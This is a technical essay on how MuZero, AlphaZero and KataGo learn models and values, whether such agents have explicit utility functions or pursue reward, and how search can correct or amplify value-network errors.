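In reinforcement learning, a model is a description of how an environment responds to actions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines it as a probability law for the next state together with a reward function. Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero's model and its evaluations from three learned functions:

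- **Representation:** s⁰ = h(o₁, ..., o_t). This turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or video frames, into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
- **Dynamics:** r^k, s^k = g(s^(k-1), a^k). Given a hidden state and a possible action, this predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction:** p^k, v^k = f(s^k). This gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

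The superscript k counts imagined moves. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once to the real board and then g three times. It can apply f after any of these steps. Researchers call this repeated use of g "unrolling" the model.

A hidden state has to let MuZero's other functions make the right predictions, but it doesn't have to resemble a board. In the tic-tac-toe position from earlier, the hidden state after X plays in the bottom-left corner has to lead to predictions such as a value near +1 for X, but it doesn't need to contain any number that means "X is in the corner".

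### How training shapes the model

Training starts from a position in a stored game. MuZero encodes it with h and then applies g to the moves that the players actually made, one after another, for K = 5 moves. At each step it compares its three predictions with what happened in the game. The total loss is

l = Σ [l^r(u, r^k) + l^v(z, v^k) + l^p(π, p^k)] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs from k = 0 to K. The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward u. The second compares the predicted value with z, and the third compares the move probabilities with the search's visit shares π at that point in the game. As in AlphaZero, the last term discourages large parameters.

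The loss doesn't compare the hidden states with the real positions, so training changes them only to improve the predictions. If the predicted value after the fifth move is wrong, training passes the error back through f, all five uses of g, and h, and adjusts all three functions.

In board games, the reward is 0 until the last move and then +1, 0 or -1, and the value target z is the final result, which people or the game's software still have to supply. Atari games award points along the way and can last half an hour, so MuZero uses a different target for them. It adds the real rewards over a fixed number of steps to the search's estimate for the position reached. The Atari value targets are therefore partly learned, even when the program records every reward correctly.

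### Searching without the rules

MuZero uses almost the same tree search as AlphaZero, except that each position in the tree is a hidden state. On each visit, the search applies the dynamics function once to add a new hidden state and the prediction function once to evaluate it. For games with intermediate rewards, the search adds the rewards predicted along the path to the value estimated at the end of the path.

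An appendix to the MuZero paper lists the three places where AlphaZero's search uses the rules. The first is working out the position after a move, for which MuZero uses the dynamics function instead.

The second is deciding which moves are legal. MuZero gets the list of legal moves for the real position at the root of the tree, but not for the imagined positions deeper in it, so its search could include placing a stone on an occupied point. In practice, the policy network soon learns to give such moves very low probabilities, because they never occur in the games it trains on.

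The third is recognising that a game has ended. When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it uses the exact terminal reward. MuZero always uses the value that its network predicts, and its search can continue past the end of the game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result after further moves.

In the earlier tic-tac-toe search, nine exact scores of -1 brought the average for X's losing move down from a mistaken +0.6 to -0.84. If MuZero's network instead rates the finished game at -0.9, the average is (0.6 - 8.1) / 10 = -0.75, which is almost as accurate. But if the network fails to recognise O's completed line and rates the game at +0.2, the average is +0.24. More visits would correct this mistake only if they led to better estimates, because no visit returns the exact result.

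The model is still accurate enough for very strong play. In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength with a network that did less computation per position (16 blocks of layers instead of 20). Even with up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, MuZero matched a search that used a perfect simulator. In 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of them. However, extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and performance levelled off at around 100 visits per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a less accurate model.

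### Value equivalence

MuZero's model can ignore most of what happens in a game, as long as the details it ignores do not affect the score. For instance, moving clouds in the background of a video game do not change which action is best. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise condition for when such a model is good enough.

In their definition, a policy π is any complete rule for choosing actions, and v_π gives the expected total reward from each state when following it. Let ṽ_π be the same quantity as calculated by the model. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

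ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in Π

The model may be wrong about anything else. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for all policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. The condition only needs to hold for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

The guarantee depends on the set of policies, Π, being complete. Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, with true values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If Π contains only policies that choose A or B, the model must get those two values right but can give C any value. If it gives C a value of 0.1, a perfect search of the model will choose B and miss the best move. If C's true value is instead -0.9 and the model gives it 0.9, the search will choose C, the worst move.

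Under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training loss also reduces an upper bound on the error in this condition. This helps explain why MuZero can work without reconstructing the board. But MuZero trains on its own games, which cover only a tiny part of the set of all policies, so the theorem does not guarantee accurate values for moves that MuZero rarely plays.

### Testing the model on unfamiliar play

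He, Moerland and colleagues (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023) tested how far the model's accuracy extends beyond MuZero's own behaviour. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (a pole-balancing task), 30 on Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real environment gave.

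For MuZero's own policy, the predictions were nearly perfect over short sequences but worsened over longer ones, even within the number of steps used in training. Among all possible sequences of four or eight actions, those MuZero was less likely to choose tended to have larger errors in all three environments.

This limits how much the agent can improve by searching. A better policy may involve actions that the current agent rarely takes, and the model evaluates those actions worst. He and colleagues used models saved early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. The models made large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test covered only five steps.

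He and colleagues also ran the search without the policy network's guidance, giving every action the same prior. This search could find good actions with a perfect simulator. With the learned model, it worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the learned priors helped a great deal. They kept the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, and tests in Cart Pole confirmed that the model's errors were smaller near that behaviour.

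The priors in AlphaZero mainly save time by directing the search to plausible moves, while in MuZero they also steer it away from action sequences whose outcomes the model predicts badly. However, the experiment used no board games, and it isolated the model by replacing the value network's estimates with random continuations simulated inside the model, which makes the search depend more on the model than it does in normal play.

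### Growing errors and averaging

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues asked why MuZero plays so well despite these errors. They trained small versions of it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (in which players try to get five stones in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They also trained a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen.

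Errors generally grew as the model predicted further ahead, but more slowly in the board games than in the Atari games. The decoded boards were accurate after a few imagined moves but blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball blurred or disappeared sooner.

The search averages the values of many positions, so it does not rely on any single one of these predictions. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive positions had much smaller errors than single values far into the future, because some values were too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancelled. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference because the errors were mostly in the same direction. They did, however, stay within a limited range.

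The direction of the errors matters because positive and negative errors can cancel out when averaged. Errors of +0.3, -0.2, +0.1 and -0.2 average to zero, whereas four errors of +0.2 average +0.2. An equal bias for every move would leave their ranking unchanged, but a bias that favours one move can make the search choose that move over a better one. Guei and colleagues argue that the search still converges on the best move if the average error for each move shrinks to zero. They base this condition on their experiments and do not prove that MuZero always meets it.

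Their measure also misses the network's errors in judging the real board. It compares the value after a series of imagined moves with the value the same network produces when given the real board, so it isolates the errors that come from the learned model. If the network misjudges the real board and the model reproduces that misjudgment perfectly, the measured error is zero.

Guei and colleagues also examined MuZero's value estimates for positions past the end of a game. In one Gomoku search, the simulated play continued after Black had won, and White completed five in a row too, but the value estimate still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about 10 moves past the end. These positions made up more of the search tree as the game neared its end and as the number of visits increased, so this accuracy matters most in long searches of late positions.

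The effect of more search on MuZero depended on the game. In Go and Gomoku, more visits made it stronger throughout the range tested. In Pong, they made no difference because it already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of visits, possibly because accumulated model errors outweighed the benefits of looking further ahead.

### Later work on the training loss

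*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows that MuZero's loss may not produce correct values in environments with chance, even with unlimited data. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the next position is worth +1 or -1. The model simulates one toss while the stored game contains another, so training pairs a simulated "heads" equally often with a real win and a real loss. The loss then pushes the predicted value of both outcomes towards 0, even if the model has the probabilities exactly right. Go and chess involve no chance, so this flaw does not affect MuZero's results in those games.

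*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies the same kind of learning in a much simpler setting, where the environment follows linear equations with random noise and guarantees are easier to prove. Such results do not automatically apply to a large neural network that plays Go.

Another approach is to account for the model's uncertainty during search. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that MuZero uses a single model and does not explicitly represent its uncertainty about the next state or reward. Disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained models can reveal some of that uncertainty. KataGo's estimate of its own error has a similar purpose, but it covers only the evaluation of positions because KataGo already has the exact rules.

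### The three systems compared

In this table, "given" means that people wrote the item into the program or that it comes from the real game, and "learned" means that it comes from a trained network.

| | AlphaZero | KataGo | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules used to look ahead | Given | Given; the network also receives them as inputs | Learned, except for the legal moves in the real position |
| Final reward of a real game | Given: win, draw or loss | Given: win or loss, plus a bounded margin term with a learned centre | Given: the result in board games, points in Atari |
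| Score of finished games in the tree | Given | Given, apart from the learned centre of the margin term | Learned |
| Value of other positions | Learned | Learned, including the expected margin | Learned |

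## Do these agents have an explicit utility function?

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It is explicit if a person can find, read and change it in the program. By that standard, AlphaZero has an explicit utility function for finished games only, KataGo has one that also applies to predicted results, and a trained MuZero has none. All three depend on learned estimates for most of their moves.

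### Four places where a utility could sit

The reward used in training is a few lines of code that turn the result of a self-play game into +1, 0 or -1. Anyone with the code can read and edit those lines, but edits affect only later training.

During play, AlphaZero and KataGo use the rules of the game to score any finished game that their search reaches. If someone changed how finished games are scored, the next search would use the new scores wherever it reached the end of a game. MuZero's search has no such score to change, because its network predicts the result even after a game has ended.

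The value network is harder to read and edit. A person can compute its output for any position, but no single parameter stands for "winning", and changing what it predicts normally means training it further.

The rule that picks the move is short and easy to edit. A programmer could make AlphaZero play the move with the highest average value instead of the one with the most visits. But the rule only turns the search results into a move and doesn't specify which outcomes are preferable.

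KataGo applies its utility formula to the network's predictions of who will win and by how much, so changing the formula's weights affects how every position in the search tree is evaluated, even in the opening. This resembles textbook decision theory, which separates how likely an outcome is from how good it is. AlphaZero's value network combines the two in a single number, so a value of 0 in chess can mean either a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. If a user decided that draws should count as losses, the certain draw would be worth -1 and the even gamble would still be worth 0, but AlphaZero's value does not distinguish them.

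### Reversing the terminal reward

Suppose someone edits AlphaZero's Go program so that a win scores -1 and a loss scores +1, without retraining the network. The effects described here follow from the algorithm and are not experimental results.

AlphaZero's play hardly changes in the opening, because the search rarely reaches a finished game and so rarely runs the edited code. The network supplies the same priors and values as before, and AlphaZero still plays to win.

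Late in the game, the effect depends on who is ahead. Suppose the opponent has just passed, so that a pass in reply would end the game. If AlphaZero is behind, passing scores exactly +1, while the network rates the other moves close to -1. AlphaZero therefore passes and gets the result that the edit rewards. If it is ahead, passing scores -1, while the network still rates other moves at, say, +0.9, so AlphaZero does not pass and continues to choose moves that keep it ahead.

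The same edit would work much better in tic-tac-toe. The board in the first section has at most five moves left, and there are no more than 325 ways to play some or all of them. A search of 800 visits would quickly reach finished games, and their exact scores would outweigh the network's estimates.

Multiplying the value network's output by -1 is not enough to fix the opening, as the tic-tac-toe board shows. Under the ordinary rules, X wins by taking the bottom-left corner and loses after any other move, so the reversed network would rate the corner at -1 and the other four moves at +1. But if three in a row loses, none of those four moves wins against good play. The top-middle and middle-right squares lead to a draw, and the middle-left and bottom-middle squares lose. For example, if X takes the middle-left square, O can reply on the middle-right, and X eventually has to take the corner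 and complete the left column.

The original estimates of -1 were based on O taking the corner and completing a diagonal, which O would now avoid. Reversing the sign changes how good each result is, but the network still predicts the moves of players who are trying to complete lines. KataGo would have the same problem if someone reversed its utility formula. Without retraining, the edit would not affect MuZero at any stage of the game.

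### Experiments with changed rules and rewards

Soemers, Mella and colleagues came close to running this test in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021). They used Hex, in which two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides. In Misère Hex, the player who makes the connection loses. They trained networks on ordinary Hex for 20 hours with a method like AlphaZero's, then had them play Misère Hex without further training. The search used 800 iterations per move and followed the new rules.

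The network trained on ordinary 11×11 Hex won none of its 300 games against a network trained on 11×11 Misère Hex. Networks from four other board sizes also won none. The search had access to the correct rules, but this did not make up for a network trained on the opposite goal.

This fits the reasoning above, but Soemers and colleagues reported only win rates, which do not show whether the networks still favored moves that would connect their sides. A transferred network can also fail for other reasons. On ordinary 11×11 Hex, a network trained on a 9×9 board won 56% of its games against one trained on an 11×11 board, but a network trained on a 13×13 board won none.

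After another 20 hours of training, this time on Misère Hex, the 11×11 network won 98% of its games against a network trained only on Misère Hex. Retraining can therefore fix the problem, although the network from the 19×19 board won only 3% of its games after the same retraining. The 11×11 network had trained for twice as long in total as its opponent, so its result does not show that starting with ordinary Hex is more efficient.

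In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch for each of nine changes to the rules of chess. One changes only the terminal reward. Stalemate, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, becomes a win for the player who forces it instead of a draw. In fast self-play games, White's average score was 53.0% under this rule and 51.8% in ordinary chess. The experiment shows how easily people can change the written goal before training, but did not test a network trained on ordinary chess under the new rule.

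*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) tested MuZero after partial retraining. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak engine has to get a cart up a hill. Reaching the top was worth 4 points, and coming almost to rest at the bottom was worth 2. Once MuZero had learned the task, the researchers cut the reward at the top to 1 and let MuZero train only near the top. An agent with an accurate model and thorough planning should then head for the bottom from anywhere, without practising the rest of the route again.

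The researchers measured how much more training MuZero needed, weighting each training step by the share of test runs that still failed. A perfect planner would score 0. MuZero scored about 2,200 with its best settings and up to 6,100 with others, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a method that learns without a model. MuZero therefore applied some, but not all, of the new information to other positions. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 visits made little difference.

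Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that MuZero adapts slowly because parts of its model and values reflect its earlier behaviour, but the measure does not test that explanation directly. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) cautions that the measure shows whether an agent adapts but little about how it learns or uses a model.

### Two readings of expected utility theory

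Expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. There are two ways to apply it to an agent.

On the "as if" reading, expected utility theory describes an agent's choices, not how it makes them, so the agent does not have to calculate anything. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. On the procedural reading, the agent has to compute the expected utility of each option and choose the option with the highest.

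Every program passes the "as if" test if any utility function is allowed, because it maximises a function that gives 1 to whatever move it makes and 0 to all others. A more useful claim is that AlphaZero chooses moves as if it were maximising the expected result of the game. This is a good approximation because AlphaZero plays well, but its estimates need not be consistent.

A Go board and its mirror image must have the same value, because the rules treat them alike. AlphaGo Zero randomly rotated or reflected each position before evaluating it, which averaged out some of the differences between orientations. Silver and colleagues dropped this step in AlphaZero because chess and shogi lack the same symmetry. AlphaZero may therefore rate a Go position and its mirror image differently. If it does, its estimates cannot all be correct expected results, whatever utilities it gives to winning and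 losing.

The procedural reading also fits only in part, because AlphaZero computes an average value, Q, for each move but chooses by visit counts. In the earlier example, after eight visits in total, move A has five visits and an average of 0.1, while move B has three visits and an average of 0.5. AlphaZero would play A, even though an agent that maximised its current estimates would play B.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* gives the exact formula behind the penalty for departing from the priors. The search approximates the shares y that maximise

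Σ q(a) y(a) - λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / y(a))

Here y(a) is the share of visits to move a, q(a) is the move's average value and π(a) is its prior. The first sum is the expected value of a move drawn with probability y(a), and the rest of the formula is the penalty. The weight λ is c√N / (m + N), where N is the number of visits, m is the number of legal moves and c is the exploration constant.

With c = 1, λ is 0.25 after 12 visits to A and B and 0.035 after 800. The formula then gives A an ideal share of 41% after 12 visits and 7% after 800, almost exactly its actual shares in the example.

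The first sum is an expected utility based on the agent's own estimates. The penalty depends instead on the policy network and the length of the search, neither of which affects how good a result is. Without the penalty, B would get every visit, but A always keeps some share because the penalty becomes infinite as the share of a move with a positive prior approaches zero.

Visit counts also lag behind new information. After eight visits, the formula already gives B 55% and A 45%, although A still has more visits. With longer searches, AlphaZero comes closer to maximising its estimated values.

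With only one visit per move, the program doesn't compare the values of different moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still played Atari games well this way, and they suggest that its policy network had already gained the benefits of search during training. Strong play therefore does not show that an agent is calculating expected utilities when it chooses a move.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

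A separate dispute is whether training an agent with rewards makes it pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that it generally does not. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

Turner argues that reward changes an agent's parameters during training so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. If people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, it may learn to recognise rubbish and put it away without forming any goal about the reward itself. During training, the reward and the tidy room always occur together, so selecting for one also selects for the other. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but did not make that their main goal.

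In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without learning a model to plan with. AlphaZero and MuZero are therefore outside its stated scope, though the original essay briefly discusses planning agents. In it, Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments, explicitly maximises reward, but he considers it irrelevant to real systems. He also thinks his main lessons apply to agents that use models, although the type of training would affect which goals they learn.

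In the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, one respondent argues that AlphaZero does optimize reward, because its search picks moves by their predicted and actual results. This argument relies partly on playing games out to the end at random, which AlphaGo did but AlphaZero does not. Another respondent expects any capable agent that chooses actions by their estimated future reward to become a reward optimizer.

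The writer gwern, quoted in the same discussion, objects even to Turner's narrower claim. Gwern's example is a machine with two levers, of which only the left one pays. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If someone stops its training and moves the payout to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one. But a network with a memory, which receives its past rewards as input, can switch after a few failures even though its parameters no longer change. The same model-free training method can therefore produce an agent that pursues reward.

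AlphaZero's networks resemble gwern's first network. They receive the position but no record of past rewards, so losing a thousand games under a new scoring rule would not change their outputs without retraining. The search does respond to the new rule, but only where it reaches finished games. So Turner's description fits the networks better, and his critics' fits the search better.

His definition of a reward optimizer is hard to apply directly to AlphaZero, because the program never has to choose between winning and receiving a reward without winning. Its only actions are legal moves, and none of them can change how the game is scored.

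### Looking ahead inside the network

Research on Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero) suggests that a policy network can do some planning itself, in addition to the tree search's planning.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Lc0's policy network without tree search. The network keeps a separate array of numbers for each square and updates it through 15 layers. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They asked whether the network's choice of move depended on information about the move the player would make after the opponent's reply.

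They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version of the board. Then they copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less likely the correct move became. In the tenth layer, the effect was unusually large for the square where the player's next move would land, equivalent on average to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the less relevant squares was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

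Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small function that reads information from the network's internal numbers. It identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy. These results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. They do not show that the network calculates values for several possible futures and compares them. The researchers chose puzzles likely to require looking ahead, and they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

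*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Diogo Cruz, 2025) later identified more parts of the same network that contribute to look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found that the network can work out the right move and still not play it. They read off its preferred move after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the solution ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were also present in these puzzles.

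The late layers tended to favour safer moves, while most of the correct moves involved sacrificing material. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to reduce this preference, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. This is evidence that the preference was a major cause of those errors, although the researchers did not work out exactly how the network implements it.

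In 97% of these puzzles, Lc0's value network rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the policy network preferred. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that Lc0 uses in training, and the correct move received 93% of the visits on average. Lc0 would play the policy network's mistake with one visit, but it usually finds the better move with enough search.

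## When should search correct a value network's errors, and when should it amplify them?

In the Lc0 puzzles, the policy network gave a wrong move a higher probability than the right one, which search usually found. Search can also amplify error, which happens when an agent chooses a move with a lower true value than the one it would have chosen without search. For AlphaZero and KataGo, the choice without search is the policy network's most probable move.

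Suppose one move is truly worth 0.6 and another 0.5. If the policy network prefers the better move and the search switches to the worse one, the search has amplified an error. It has only failed to correct an error if it keeps a worse move that the policy network already preferred. Telling these cases apart after a long search and a loss requires knowing what the program would have played without searching. Search can also improve a program's play on average and still amplify errors in particular positions.

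### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is correct on average. Overestimating an option makes it more likely to be picked, so the errors of the picked options average above zero even when the errors across all options average zero.

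Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) revised the figures for a choice between three options with evenly spaced true values. The estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Disappointment is the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
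|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The optimizer's curse alone does not imply that search amplifies errors. The chosen option falls furthest short of its estimate, on average, when the options are equally good, and then no choice is worse than another. If all the estimates are equally accurate and the agent knows nothing else about the options, the option with the highest estimate is still its best guess. The risk of a bad choice is greater when some estimates are less accurate than others, because a large error can lift a mediocre option above a good one.

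### One good move and thirty uncertain ones

Suppose a program is choosing among 31 moves. One has a true value of 0.60, and the value network estimates it without error. The other 30 have a true value of 0.50, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. Without search, the program would play the 0.60 move because its policy network gives that move the highest probability.

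The highest of the thirty uncertain estimates averages about 0.70. The essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a matching figure from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which the highest estimate among thirty equally good options is about two standard deviations too high. A search that looked one move ahead and chose the highest estimate would pick a worse move 99% of the time.

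Now suppose the search evaluates several positions below each uncertain move and averages them. If the errors are independent, averaging n of them divides their standard deviation by √n:

| Errors averaged per move | Standard deviation of the average | Typical highest estimate | Chance of choosing a worse move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 4% |
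| 100 | 0.01 | 0.52 | practically 0 |

The same value network can therefore lead to amplification in a short search and to the right move in a longer one.

Averaging does not help if all the positions below a move share the same error. The average of 100 positions is then as wrong as a single estimate, and the highest of the thirty averages is still about 0.70. This could happen in Go if the network wrongly evaluates a group as safe after a move, and the group stays on the board in every position the search examines.

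Real errors probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If any two errors below the same move have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 - ρ) / n)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single error. With ρ = 0.25, even an unlimited number of positions reduces the standard deviation only to 0.05, as if the search had averaged four independent errors. The program would still choose a worse move about half the time.

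Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate with Bayes' rule before comparing the options. Suppose the true values of such moves are known to vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Since the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the adjustment keeps only 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²) = 20% of an estimate's distance from 0.50. An estimate of 0.70 becomes 0.54, so the move worth 0.60 is chosen. This method requires knowing how large the errors are, which AlphaZero does not estimate. KataGo predicts its own errors, but it uses these predictions to weight positions within an average, not to adjust the values themselves.

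AlphaZero's search handles overrated moves differently, by giving them more visits. If the errors below such a move are independent, those visits pull its average back towards 0.50, and the search then switches to another move. It doesn't need to visit each of the thirty moves 100 times, because it can spend few visits on those that already look bad.

Silver and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why MCTS might suit neural networks better than the search in traditional chess programs. Those programs use minimax, which passes the value of each player's best move up the tree, so a large error in one position can reach the root. MCTS averages over many positions, so errors "tend to cancel out". Silver and colleagues did not test this explanation separately from the rest of AlphaZero.

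### Taking the maximum of a larger tree

The thirty-move example has a fixed number of options, but a deeper search compares many more positions. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) worked out how this affects an agent that learned to play Atari games without search and then had search added.

Their search uses an exact simulator to try every sequence of d actions. It adds up the real rewards along each sequence and the learned value at the end:

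Q_d(s, a) = max [Σ γᵗ r_t + γᵈ Q̂(s_d, a_d)]

The maximum is over all sequences that start with action a in state s, and the sum runs from t = 0 to d - 1. r_t is the reward at step t, and Q̂ is the agent's learned estimate of the total future reward. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

Hallak and colleagues make two main assumptions:

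- **Errors.** The errors in Q̂ are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero. Their standard deviation is σ_o after the action that the agent would normally choose and σ_e after any other action. The second is larger because the agent saw few such positions late in training.
- **True values.** The rewards along a sequence and the true value at its end depend only on whether the first action is the agent's usual one. Hallak and colleagues call this a worst case, because the rewards do not help the search tell the sequences apart.

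If there are A actions, A^(d-1) sequences start with the usual action and A^d - A^(d-1) start with another. The other actions therefore have two unfair advantages. Their estimates are noisier, and when A is greater than 2 there are also more of them to take the maximum over. In a large tree, the resulting difference in bias is approximately

√(2 log A) × (σ_e √d - σ_o √(d - 1)) - (σ_e - σ_o) / 2

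multiplied by γᵈ. Before discounting, it grows roughly in proportion to √(d log A), so extra depth and extra actions both make it worse.

To put numbers on this, suppose there are four actions, σ_o is 0.10, σ_e is 0.20 and γ is 0.99. The average maximum of the corresponding number of normal errors gives these biases:

| Search depth | Bias of the usual action | Bias of the best-looking alternative | Difference after discounting |
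|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

At depth 4, the usual action's true value would have to be more than 0.30 higher for its estimate to be higher on average.

Hallak and colleagues point out that the discount eventually outweighs the bias, because γᵈ shrinks exponentially while the bias grows only with √d. But with γ = 0.99, the discounted bias keeps growing until a depth of about 50, where four actions per step give around 10^30 sequences. In a real game, deeper search can help sooner, because it also collects more exact rewards, which the worst-case assumption treats as uninformative.

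Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved a related limit in *Surprising Negative Results for Generative Adversarial Tree Search*. If the simulator is exact and every learned value is within e of the true value, then the estimated value of a d-step plan that ends in a learned value is wrong by at most γᵈe. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the limit after five steps is still 0.95e. This worst-case limit also doesn't rule out the selection effect, since every estimate can stay within it while the chosen one is consistently too high.

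Hallak and colleagues correct for the bias by subtracting the expected difference from every sequence that starts with an unusual action. They estimate the size of the errors from how much the value of each action changes when the search looks one step further. Under their assumptions, the usual action then has a higher average estimate than the best-looking alternative exactly when its true value is higher. A larger tree then helps, because the maximum of many random errors varies less than a single error.

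### How much of this applies to AlphaZero

AlphaZero averages the values of the positions it searches below a move instead of taking their maximum. If every position had equal weight, errors with a mean of zero would not bias this average. Choosing the move with the highest average would still introduce some bias, but that bias would shrink as the averages became more accurate. However, the search visits promising moves more often, so their values dominate the average. As the number of visits grows, the average approaches the value of the best-looking continuation, and some of the bias from taking a maximum returns.

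The opponent's turns push the bias in the other direction. Atari agents choose every action in a sequence, whereas in Go the opponent chooses every second move and picks the one that looks worst for the program. In the thirty-move example, suppose each uncertain move allows thirty equally good replies, again with independent errors in their estimates. The lowest estimate is then about 0.30 instead of 0.50, so the search prefers the move worth 0.60. This bias against uncertain moves could make the search miss one that is actually better.

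AlphaZero's priors act somewhat like Hallak and colleagues' correction, because a move with a low prior needs a higher average value to be visited. But a prior reflects how often earlier searches chose a move, not how accurate the move's value estimate is, and the prior's influence fades as visits accumulate.

The assumption that errors are independent is the one least likely to hold in Go. If all the positions below a move share an error, a deeper tree adds no new independent errors, so the bias stops growing with depth, but averaging can't remove the shared error. AlphaZero's board games also have no discount, so an error 50 moves ahead counts as much as one on the next move unless the search reaches the end of the game.

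### Lookahead pathology

In the early 1980s, long before neural networks played Go, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl analysed simple artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes the decision "more and more random". Nau later demonstrated the effect in a game designed by Pearl, where players take turns splitting a randomly filled board and keeping one part until one square is left, which decides the winner.

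Errors can build up during search. Suppose every position has two moves, and an evaluation function misclassifies 10% of positions as won or lost, independently of each other. Directly evaluating a lost position gives a false win 10% of the time. Both moves from that position lose, so searching one move ahead gives a false win if the evaluation is wrong about either resulting position, which happens 1 - 0.9² = 19% of the time.

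The search does slightly better on a won position at first. It misses the win only if it misjudges the winning move and also correctly rejects the losing one, which happens 9% of the time. But the players alternate, so each kind of error leads to the other kind one level up. After two levels of search, both error rates are about 17%. After four levels they are about 27%, and after six they are between 35% and 38%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

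Chess programs, however, play better when they search deeper. The usual explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have similar values. A player who is a queen ahead usually has several winning moves. If both moves win in the example above, the search misses the win only if it misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time. Lopsided positions are also easier to evaluate. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that modelling the evaluation error appropriately, with real-valued scores instead of "win" and "loss", was enough to remove the pathology.

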